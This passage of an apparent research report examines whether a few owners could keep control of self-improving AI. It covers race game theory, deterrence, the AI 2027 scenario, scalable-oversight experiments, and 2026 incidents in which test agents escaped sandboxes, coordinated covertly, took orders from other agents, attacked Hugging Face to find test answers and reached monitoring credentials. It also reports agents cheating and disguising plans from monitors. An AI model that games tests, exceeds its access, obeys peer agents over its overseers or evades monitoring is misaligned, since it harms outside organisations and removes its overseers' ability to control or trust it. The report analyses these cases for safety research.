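A second process might add no danger to the first. This would be the case if self-improving AI either always ends humanity, whoever starts it, or never does, and nobody knows which. With d at 3/2, the ten then receive −1/2 if they start, whether or not the rival does. If they hold back, they receive 0 if the rival also holds back and −3/2 if it starts. There are now two equilibria, one where neither player starts and one where both do. In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own choice.

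Conitzer compares this to two neighbours sharing a house that may be extremely flammable. Either would be mad to light candles if they lived there alone. But if one neighbour lights candles anyway, the other loses nothing by doing the same, because the first neighbour's candles are already enough to burn the house down if it is that flammable. He thinks people could end up in this absurd position through habit. The neighbours have always lit small candles, and they keep lighting candles when the shops start selling only huge ones. AI companies are similarly used to everyone pushing ahead.

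In this version, the more dangerous the ten believe self-improvement to be, the less they need to trust the rival in order to hold back. If the chance that the rival starts is q, they lose dq on average by holding back and d − 1 by starting, so they should hold back if q is below 1 − 1/d. With d at 3/2, they need to be at least two-thirds sure that the rival will hold back. With d at 10, they should hold back unless they are more than 90% sure that the rival will start.

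This gives some support to the case for fewer groups. Suppose each rival has a 10% chance of starting and a single process does all the possible damage. If d is 3/2, the ten do better to hold back when they have three rivals. With four rivals, the chance that at least one starts is 34%, just enough to make starting worthwhile. If d is 10, the ten do better to hold back even with 21 rivals.

Conitzer thinks the damages from the two processes probably add up in part. If d is 3/2, following a rival is worthwhile when less than two-thirds of the second process's damage adds to the first's.

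Rivals may also disagree about d. Suppose the ten put it at 3/2 and their rival puts it at 1/4. The rival starts whatever the ten do. If the damages add up, the ten still hold back and suffer the damage from the rival's process. If the damage is shared, the rival's lower estimate leads both groups to start, because the ten expect the damage whether or not they hold back.

Conitzer also gives no special penalty to a player left behind, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect officials to feel such a penalty strongly. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that governments might accept a risk above 10% of losing control rather than fall behind. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

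Fear of falling behind can give the ten a reason to start even in the most reassuring case, where damages add up and d is 3/2. Suppose that being the only one not to start lowers their payoff by a further 1. If the rival starts, they get −2 by starting too and −2.5 by holding back, so they start. If the rival holds back, they still do better to hold back. Restraint was previously their best choice whatever the rival did, but now it depends on trusting the rival to hold back too.

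*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports a similar view of competition between states, held by Katzke and Futerman and separately by Young. They call the race a trust dilemma and argue that racing makes both war and loss of control more likely, and that mutual restraint is therefore the only sound strategy for rational states.

The benefit of 1 also depends on control. If the ten think they have only an even chance of controlling what they build, they might count the benefit as 1/2, and with damages that add up they should start only if d is below 1/2. Owners who doubt their control therefore have a selfish reason to wait, while overconfident owners will start when they shouldn't and be among those harmed.

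### Delegating to keep up

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the owners could lose much of their control without any coup or decisive race. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and make decisions. If AI does these things better and more cheaply, institutions that rely on it will outcompete those that rely on people. Institutions will then have less reason to serve human interests, and people will have less power to make them do so, even if no AI plots against anyone.

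Hendrycks and colleagues describe how this could happen inside companies and armies. AI first writes emails and handles administration, then runs projects, departments and supply chains. Managers who insist on making decisions themselves fall behind those who don't. A government has to keep relying on automated defences because taking AI out of its armed forces would endanger the country's security. People also lose the skills they would need to take over again. Each step saves time or money and looks sensible when it is taken, but it makes the AI harder to stop.

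Suppose two companies start at the same size. In the first, the owners approve every major decision, and the company grows by 10% a year. In the second, the owners leave those decisions to AI, and the company grows by 30% a year. After ten years, the second company has 84% of their combined business. Even if most owners prefer to keep their authority, those who give it up could end up with the most resources.

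This pressure affects owners differently from workers. A worker replaced by AI loses wages straight away, while an owner keeps the shares, the profits and the legal right to dismiss everyone, and may become much richer. But if the owner also approves decisions, he slows the business just as his managers did, and he has the same reason to step aside. He may keep his income but have only nominal control, because he can't use his formal rights without damaging the business.

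An owner can refuse to hand decisions to the AI and accept slower growth, which a worker usually can't do. A group with no close rivals would lose even less by refusing. Here again, a small group of controllers has an advantage, but only if they use their freedom to keep making decisions. An owner with no rivals may hand decisions over anyway because the AI makes better ones, or because he would rather do something else.

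### Deterrence between states

Governments may try to stop one another from racing. Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that seeks to dominate the world through AI. A state could begin by spying on the project, then secretly damage its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

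A rival has a reason to act whether or not the project's owners can control their AI, because owners who control it may dominate everyone else, and an AI they can't control endangers every country. Hendrycks and colleagues think that if a state lets AI research run by itself at full speed, loss of control is "highly likely and the default" even with the best safeguards that existed when they wrote.

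The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile as

(I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where I is the upfront cost, D is the damage if the strike fails, and π is the probability that it destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used. Suppose I is 10 and D is 1,000. A strike with a 50% chance of success needs a prize of more than 1,020, and one with a 10% chance needs more than 9,100. If each side can reliably strike back, attacking makes no sense and both survive by waiting.

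Waiting is not safe in a race to build advanced AI. The paper assumes that whoever first builds an aligned system will dominate the rest completely, leaving the loser unable to retaliate. If the leader's system is misaligned, the follower suffers the same ruin without having had any say. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals try to solve this by threatening to attack a project before the race is over, which works only if they can tell in time how far the project has got.

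*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence a promising alternative to racing, because mutual threats slow both sides. But it also says deterrence could become dangerous if AI projects learned to resist hackers and saboteurs. Rivals could then threaten each other only with missiles, and threatening a nuclear power with missiles is a poor basis for peace. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites several writers with different views, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work".

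If the ten hesitated to shut down an AI that had got out of hand, a foreign state that felt threatened might cut the power for them. The threat of such an attack might also give them an excuse to go slowly. But they would also be tempted to hide their work, spread copies of the AI across many sites and let it run its own cyber defences, because human defenders are too slow. These measures make a project harder for enemies to stop, and would do the same for its owners. No source here has measured which effect of the threat is larger. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to let others see into their data centres, which would help the owners if it meant they never had to build an AI that could survive an attack.

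### *AI 2027* and tabletop exercises

Game theory leaves out most of what would happen between decisions, and scenarios are an attempt to fill that in. In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Its AI, Agent-4, does most of the company's research. OpenBrain's researchers then find evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, while a Chinese competitor is only a couple of months behind. A small committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide what to do, and the story has a different ending for each decision.

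In the first ending, the committee makes some quick fixes and carries on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4 and not to the company. Agent-5 is brilliant and helpful, so the committee gives it more and more authority. The American and Chinese AIs later make an agreement, which their governments think serves them. The committee loses any power to stop the AI long before it kills nearly everyone.

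In the second ending, the committee slows down. It makes it harder for copies of Agent-4 to communicate privately, brings in outside researchers and eventually shuts Agent-4 down. The company goes back to an older system and builds new ones that reason in language people can read. The new systems become superintelligent and stay under control, which leaves the committee with enormous power over everyone else. Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't endorse everything the committee does, and they consider the ending's technical assumptions optimistic.

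Both endings start with the same people, AI and rival. In the second, the committee keeps control because it acts while people can still read and test what the AI does, and because outsiders come in to help. This agrees with the argument about staff who could refuse, but the story can't be evidence for it, because the writers decided that readable reasoning would work. They could have written an ending in which the committee slowed down and the new systems deceived it anyway.

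A detailed story can also seem more probable than it is. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only about an 11% chance of happening. The individual steps can still be useful. For example, the ten people could ask how they would find out if an AI in their own company were designing its successor, as Agent-4 does. If they have no answer, their plans have a gap, even if the rest of the story is unlikely.

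In tabletop exercises, players take the parts of company heads, governments and sometimes the AI, and a facilitator works out what follows from their choices. Kokotajlo and his co-authors drew on about 25 of these exercises in writing *AI 2027*. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2024) reported on 43 sessions of another game, *Intelligence Rising*, run over four years. Races between players tended to make the game's world unstable. International agreements often emerged, but players had trouble making them hold, and weak computer security or an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

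Unlike a payoff table, these exercises can show how people behave when they are short of time and distrust one another. For instance, a player might approve a risky system after hearing a rumour about a competitor. But players know it is a game, and the facilitator's beliefs about AI affect what happens when a player takes a risk. A human also has to play the superintelligence, and can only try what a clever person would think of during the session.

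## Experiments with overseers weaker than what they oversee

Researchers can experiment with existing AI systems instead of asking a person to play the superintelligence. They pair a stronger system with a weaker overseer, human or AI, and set questions whose answers they know but the overseer doesn't. The overseer judges what the stronger system says or does, and the researchers count how often the overseer is right.

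The ten owners would be in the overseer's position, except that nobody could tell them afterwards whether they had judged correctly. These experiments show which kinds of oversight hold up better as the gap in ability widens, but not how the owners would do against the twelfth system.

### Rating the overseer and the overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had AI models play four games in which one model tries to get something past another. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often each player wins. If the overseer's rating is g points below its opponent's, its expected win rate is

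1 / (1 + 10^(g/400)).

For a gap of 400 points, 10^(400/400) is 10, so the overseer should win one game in 11.

| Overseer's rating compared with its opponent's | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 400 points higher | 91% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 100 points lower | 36% |
| 200 points lower | 24% |
| 400 points lower | 9% |
| 800 points lower | 1% |

Each model had one rating for general ability, taken from the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, and two more for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. The games were:

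- **Mafia.** One player secretly belongs to the Mafia, and five villagers try to identify it through discussion before it eliminates them.
- **Debate.** Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge picks one.
- **Backdoor Code.** One model hides a malicious function in a program that still passes its tests, and another inspects the program.
- **Wargames.** One model plays an AI that wants to escape from a fictional company, another plays the company's monitor, and a third narrates and decides whether the AI got out.

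Engels and colleagues then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseer were 400 points behind in general ability, using lines fitted to their results rather than counts from actual games. The estimated rates were 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. A judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, so the 51.7% in Debate means the judge has learned almost nothing from the debate.

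General ability helped overseers and their opponents by different amounts. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but hardly better opponents. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than inspectors did, because more capable attackers were more likely to write a backdoor that worked. They did not hide their backdoors any better. The Wargames result depends heavily on the narrator, the model Gemini 2.0 Flash, which reused story elements. For example, a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma, whom the AI tries to manipulate, appeared in 12% of the transcripts.

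In some games, extra intelligence eventually stops helping. Engels and colleagues tested this with a game in which two players take turns counting upwards by one to four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who starts with "1" and then always takes the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21 can't lose, even to a superintelligence. If the owners could turn part of their oversight into a game like this, a more capable successor would have no advantage in that part. Checking a mathematical proof line by line comes close to such a game, but deciding whether a research plan is safe doesn't.

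### Chains of overseers

The owners might cross a large gap in capability in several small steps. A model they trust oversees one slightly more capable, and if that model passes, it oversees the next. Using more steps makes each one easier, but every step has to succeed, so it also adds more chances of failure.

The table applies the formula of Engels and colleagues to a system 800 points above the trusted overseer, assuming that each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. It covers two kinds of task. In the first, an overseer beats an equally capable opponent 91% of the time, an advantage of 400 points. In the second, neither role has an advantage.

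| Steps in the chain | Success when the task favours the overseer | Success when it favours neither |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

With two steps, each covers 400 points, which exactly cancels the overseer's advantage in the first task. Each step has an even chance of success, so both succeed a quarter of the time. Four steps work best, but the chain still fails two times in three. On the second task, using a chain lowers the chance of success.

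The owners would have to repeat this for each new system. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring the "control half-life", the time until the chance of still having control falls to one half. If each handover to a successor has a 10% chance of failing, the half-life is about 6.6 handovers, or under seven months at one a month. With a 1% chance of failing, it is about 69 handovers, or nearly six years.

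These calculations treat the steps as independent, but Engels and colleagues warn that real steps might not be. If an overseer wrongly approves one system, that system inspects the next one and may not try to find problems.

### One adviser or two

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI cleverer than themselves. A judge who couldn't find the flaw in an AI's false argument unaided might still recognise it once a second AI, as clever as the first, pointed it out. Most experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. Experimenters usually assign the adviser the wrong answer in half the cases, without telling the judge which.

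Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested both methods with questions about science-fiction stories. The AI advisers had read the story, while the judges saw only the question, two possible answers and the arguments. A tool marked which quotations came from the story. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

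| Help given to the judge | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

They also made the advisers more persuasive, mainly by having them write several arguments and keep the one that another model rated most likely to convince a judge. AI judges became more accurate when two more persuasive models debated, but less accurate when a single adviser became more persuasive. With a single adviser, persuasiveness helped those arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. This is a problem for owners who rely on one AI, because training on human approval also rewards answers that convince people.

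Other work also suggests that relying on a single adviser is risky. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which many human judges judged incorrectly because their adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. Questioning the adviser may not help. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), a small AI judge that could question the adviser seemed easier to manipulate than one that only read the adviser's case.

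The judges in the story experiment lacked information more than intelligence. They could have answered most of the questions themselves if they had been allowed to read the story, so debate may have helped them mainly by supplying the right quotations. The ten owners, however, might have all the information and still not understand it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a case closer to that of a few powerful people overseeing self-improving AI. A strong model tried to solve a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with its solution, and a weaker model that could see everything judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other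 two.

Elasky and colleagues think debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two pairings where debate failed, the judges checked much less once a critic had joined in, and treated its objections as one more opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but people in organisations also tend to check less carefully when they know that someone else is checking. The critic's first statement brought nearly all of the benefit, so the owners might need one good objection more than a long argument.

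### How people judge debates

An adviser can make use of the opinions people already hold. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI advisers. Debate between two advisers raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Single advisers also tended to make people more confident, whether or not their judgments were correct.

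Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a harder test with 507 judges. The topics were ones few people know much about, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with the wrong general belief. Each judge read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again did not improve it.

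Debate therefore helped, but the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges a related question that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a benefit that carries over, but the rise was not statistically significant in their own test.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges in the same study. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Most other AI judges didn't gain nearly as much as the human judges did. The owners would have to leave most debates to AI judges because they couldn't read them all themselves.

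Cooperation between advisers might suit the weakest judges better than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested two AI advisers that worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to defeat each other. The weakest AI judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, but the stronger judges did about 3% worse. A weak judge may find it easier to check an agreement reached in small steps than to decide between two sophisticated arguments. But cooperation would also be the ideal format for two advisers who both wanted to mislead the judge.

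### Weak teachers and strong students

The owners would need to train a new system as well as judge its answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) asked what happens when a strong model learns from a weaker one. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could have done.

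They measured success by how far the student rose from the weak teacher's score toward the fully trained strong model's score, as a share of the gap between the two. If the teacher scores 60%, the fully trained model 90% and the student 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that only matches its teacher has recovered none of it.

When researchers trained GPT-4 on a range of language tasks using labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. It recovered nearly 80% when they changed the training to give more weight to its own confident answers. GPT-4 already had much of the ability these tasks required, so the labels only had to show it what to do. This is encouraging for the owners of a superintelligence, who can't teach it much but might still be able to direct it.

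The student recovered much less of the gap when it had to learn which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to teaching a system what its owners want. Burns and colleagues also give two reasons why the real task could be harder. A superhuman AI would probably be very good at predicting its human teachers' mistakes, so it might learn to reproduce them. And GPT-4 had already been trained on a great deal of human writing about the tasks it was learning, whereas nobody has written examples of superhuman work that a future system could be trained on.

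### AI researchers take over the experiments

In April 2026, Anthropic gave this problem to AI. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing their findings in a forum, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000.

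The best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on programming. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training systems, it produced no significant improvement. They suspect their trial was too simple, but also note that the AI researchers tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

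The agents could submit as many answers as they liked to a scoring program that checked them against the correct ones. Owners overseeing a superhuman system would have no such program, and weak-to-strong training is meant to work without one. The agents also found ways to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the student to choose that answer. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) warns that later systems might produce an "alien science" whose ideas people can no longer check.

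*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a broader study, in which copies of Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery, seeking power and following malicious instructions hidden in documents. For each behaviour, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them and comparing scores. The best methods reduced all ten behaviours, and also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

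For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had to submit their ideas without testing and improving them. The agents could test about 150 methods and keep the best, which also inflates their score. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance typically shifted each score by three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. Anthropic reports in its summary that Claude closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception and people closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of six researchers' methods. Claude's best method was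 only 20% better than the best human one.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often they reran the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. A monitor found these attempts by reading the agents' reasoning, and none of the methods the study reports came from cheating. The monitor and the agents were all Claude Opus 4.8, so they may share blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

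One smaller experiment comes close to what the ten owners would need. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to correct the same ten failures in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an eighth of what Anthropic's models had gained between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 also guided its work with the same kind of behavioural test that the researchers used to grade it.

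The method needs a test for each fault, and nobody can write one for a fault that has not yet appeared. Chen and colleagues also expect some failures to show up only after an AI has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow. They worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. The owners would have to wait for the experiments before approving each successor, or approve it without the results.

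### Owners who depend on AI advice

An owner who has heard both sides must still decide when to overrule the AI. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination did better than the people alone when they were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

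As the AI improves, the owners would therefore tend to lose money by intervening. They would see from their records that they had usually been wrong to overrule it, and they would be tempted to stop. But these experiments measured performance on ordinary tasks, and a veto may still be worth keeping to prevent rare disasters. If checking costs a company 1% of its value each year and prevents a 2% annual risk of losing everything, it is worth paying for, although it looks like a waste in almost every year.

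*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes consultancy as a setting that can bring out automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine recommends. It cites evidence that judges agree more often with stronger advisers even as the judges' accuracy falls. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI can be more persuasive than human experts at persuasion. Experience with human advisers therefore gives little protection to an owner who takes pride in being hard to fool.

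The experiments suggest some precautions. Before approving a successor, the owners could have one AI argue against it and check at least some of that AI's objections themselves. They could also vote before discussing the decision. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's judgements in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges in their study. Discussion was riskier because, in groups of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong one. The pattern reversed in more varied groups, but ten owners who have worked together for years, use the same AI and share a financial interest may not be that varied.

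Debate is also less useful if the debaters cooperate. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other's mistakes. A critic built by a rival company would be less likely to do this, but the owners might not want a rival's AI to examine their best system. They may still have little choice but to rely on some kind of AI. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, notes that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests. It warns that people may struggle to verify this oversight.

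Even the best accuracy for human judges would be too low for a chain of successors. If the owners judged each new system with the 88% accuracy that people achieved in the story experiment, and their errors were independent, they would have only about a 22% chance of judging twelve systems in a row correctly. With the 78% accuracy of people who had a single adviser, the chance would be about 5%. Some errors would be harmless, such as rejecting a good successor, but the owners wouldn't know which ones.

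### Known answers and small gaps

Researchers need to know the right answers to score an experiment, so they choose questions that somebody can settle. The owners would most need help with questions that nobody can settle, such as whether a successor AI will stay obedient once it has more power. Nobody knows whether a judge who does well in the experiments would also do well on those questions.

People can also still follow or check what the stronger systems in these experiments produce. The people who judged debates about mirror life lacked expertise, but they could follow every sentence, and the debaters were limited to 100 words per contribution, whereas Conitzer's dog can't follow the argument at all. The gap between a GPT-2-level teacher and GPT-4 was far larger than the gap in those debates, but both models had learned from human writing, and people could still check GPT-4's answers.

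The straight lines that Engels and colleagues fitted to their games are based on models available by early 2025. Extending them to a system twelve designs ahead assumes that nothing new happens on the way, such as an AI finding a kind of backdoor that inspectors have not thought to look for. The opponents in the games were also models that were only pretending to escape, because the researchers had told them to act as adversaries. A real adversary might be more dangerous because it had practised or wanted to succeed.

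The owners could get more relevant evidence by testing their overseers on each new generation. They could have one copy of the latest system hide a fault in a proposed successor, then see whether the overseers found it. The owners would know what the fault was, and the test would involve the real gap in ability between the overseers and the latest system. However, they would have to trust the copy to hide the fault as well as it could. If it deliberately did a poor job, the overseers would pass the test and the owners would approve systems they should have stopped.

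## What AI company leaders could see and stop in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each discovered that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Nobody had planted these faults for the companies to find. A few people at each company had authority over the agents, much like the ten owners. The dates of the incidents show how soon these people learned what their AI was doing, and what they could still stop.

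### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest account of the best-known incident. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It then tested some of its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 computer-security problems. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service and got onto the internet. From July 11 to 13, they attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, mostly to look for answers to the test.

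California later sued OpenAI over this and other incidents. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports the state's estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took 17,600 actions against Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. If most of the actions fell within that time, the agents averaged nearly five a minute, day and night, and July 11 was a Saturday.

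The agents did not need to want power to do this. The 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but believed that the scoring program also checked how they had found it. It did not, so the attack had no effect on their scores.

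Agents also took orders from one another. One recognised that Hugging Face was outside its task and held back. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. Some agents refused to join in, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. An AI that follows instructions is of limited use to the ten owners if it can't tell their instructions from those of another copy of itself.

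### Warnings that did not reach the right people

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw others on the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. California alleges that the staff mistook the activity for part of the test. The mistake is easy to understand, because the agents' task was to break into software.

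On July 4 the agents overloaded the shared service and it failed. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. It rebuilt the service, on July 8 by its own account, and restarted the tests. The agents were back on the internet by that day. The leaders handling the incident did not understand why the message board mattered, although their colleagues had seen an agent using it about five weeks earlier.

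In this case, the people who needed the facts didn't get them because of an ordinary failure to pass on information, not because the facts were too complicated to grasp. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026), relaying Reuters, cites five people who said that more general concerns about security did reach OpenAI's executives and board.

OpenAI also had a program that could have helped by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. OpenAI was using it on many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The company estimates that the program's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour.

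A more careful company might therefore have prevented the attack with existing tools. California goes further, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's experiments partly support this. When OpenAI gave the models the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get, they were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the ExploitGym tests.

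This is good news for the ten owners only as long as their AI writes its reasoning in words people can follow and the monitor keeps working. Between July 13 and 19, the agents also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Axios reports that these included credentials from the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the tool meant to catch it, though neither Axios nor OpenAI reports that any did.

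In October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

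### How long the companies took to find out

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. It had caught and contained the intruder but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI says that an alert from its own monitoring on July 19 led it to the agents, and that it linked them to the attack on July 20. It then notified Hugging Face, and it told the public on July 21.

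California gives a different version, in which OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. Even in OpenAI's version, the victim had announced the attack three days before OpenAI's alert. That alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI, so OpenAI might have taken longer to discover what they had done elsewhere if they had left its systems alone.

Other incidents took longer to come to light. On June 18 an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into outside organisations' computer systems in test runs dating back to April.

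| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent first gets onto the internet without permission, May 26 | OpenAI opens a security investigation, July 5 | 40 |
| OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert, June 27 | The attack on Hugging Face begins, July 11 | 14 |
| The attack begins, July 11 | OpenAI traces it to its agents, July 20 | 9 |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack, July 16 | OpenAI traces it to its agents, July 20 | 4 |
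| An OpenAI agent opens the Medicare files, June 18 | OpenAI learns of it, August | 44 to 74 |
| An OpenAI agent opens the Medicare files, June 18 | OpenAI tells the government, September 10 | 84 |
| Anthropic's earliest test runs concerned, April | Anthropic's disclosure, July 30 | 91 to 120 |

The last figure is an upper limit on how long Anthropic took to find out, since it may have known before it told the public.

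If the ten owners' AI designed a successor every month, a delay of nine days would be less than a third of a generation, and a delay of 84 days would be nearly three generations. With the longer delay, the owners might not learn that the twelfth system had disobeyed them until the fifteenth was almost ready. They would then have to check all three successors for the same fault.

OpenAI responded faster later in the year. On September 20, another research model gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI says its next pause began that day, so it seems to have noticed almost immediately. By then it had begun requiring chain-of-thought monitoring when its most capable models use tools in training or testing. One quick response is weak evidence of lasting improvement, especially since the dates come from OpenAI, but it suggests that much of the summer's delay was avoidable.

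OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Before this change, the staff who saw the June 27 alert could let the test run because they were not convinced anything was wrong. At the pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents could still take about 150 actions in 30 minutes.

The company wants severe alerts to eventually trigger shutdown automatically. That would remove the half-hour delay, but the owners would then depend on a machine to detect the emergency. They could also keep a manual switch, though it would help only with emergencies somebody noticed.

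### Incidents missing from the record

OpenAI found more incidents once it began reviewing its records. By September 26 it had notified over 100 organisations of unwanted activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the review covered about 50 petabytes of data and that OpenAI expected it to take months.

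Even if only a millionth of the 50 petabytes, or 50 gigabytes, were text worth reading, the ten owners would need about 20 years to read it at the rate used earlier in this report. They would again depend on software to choose what they read.

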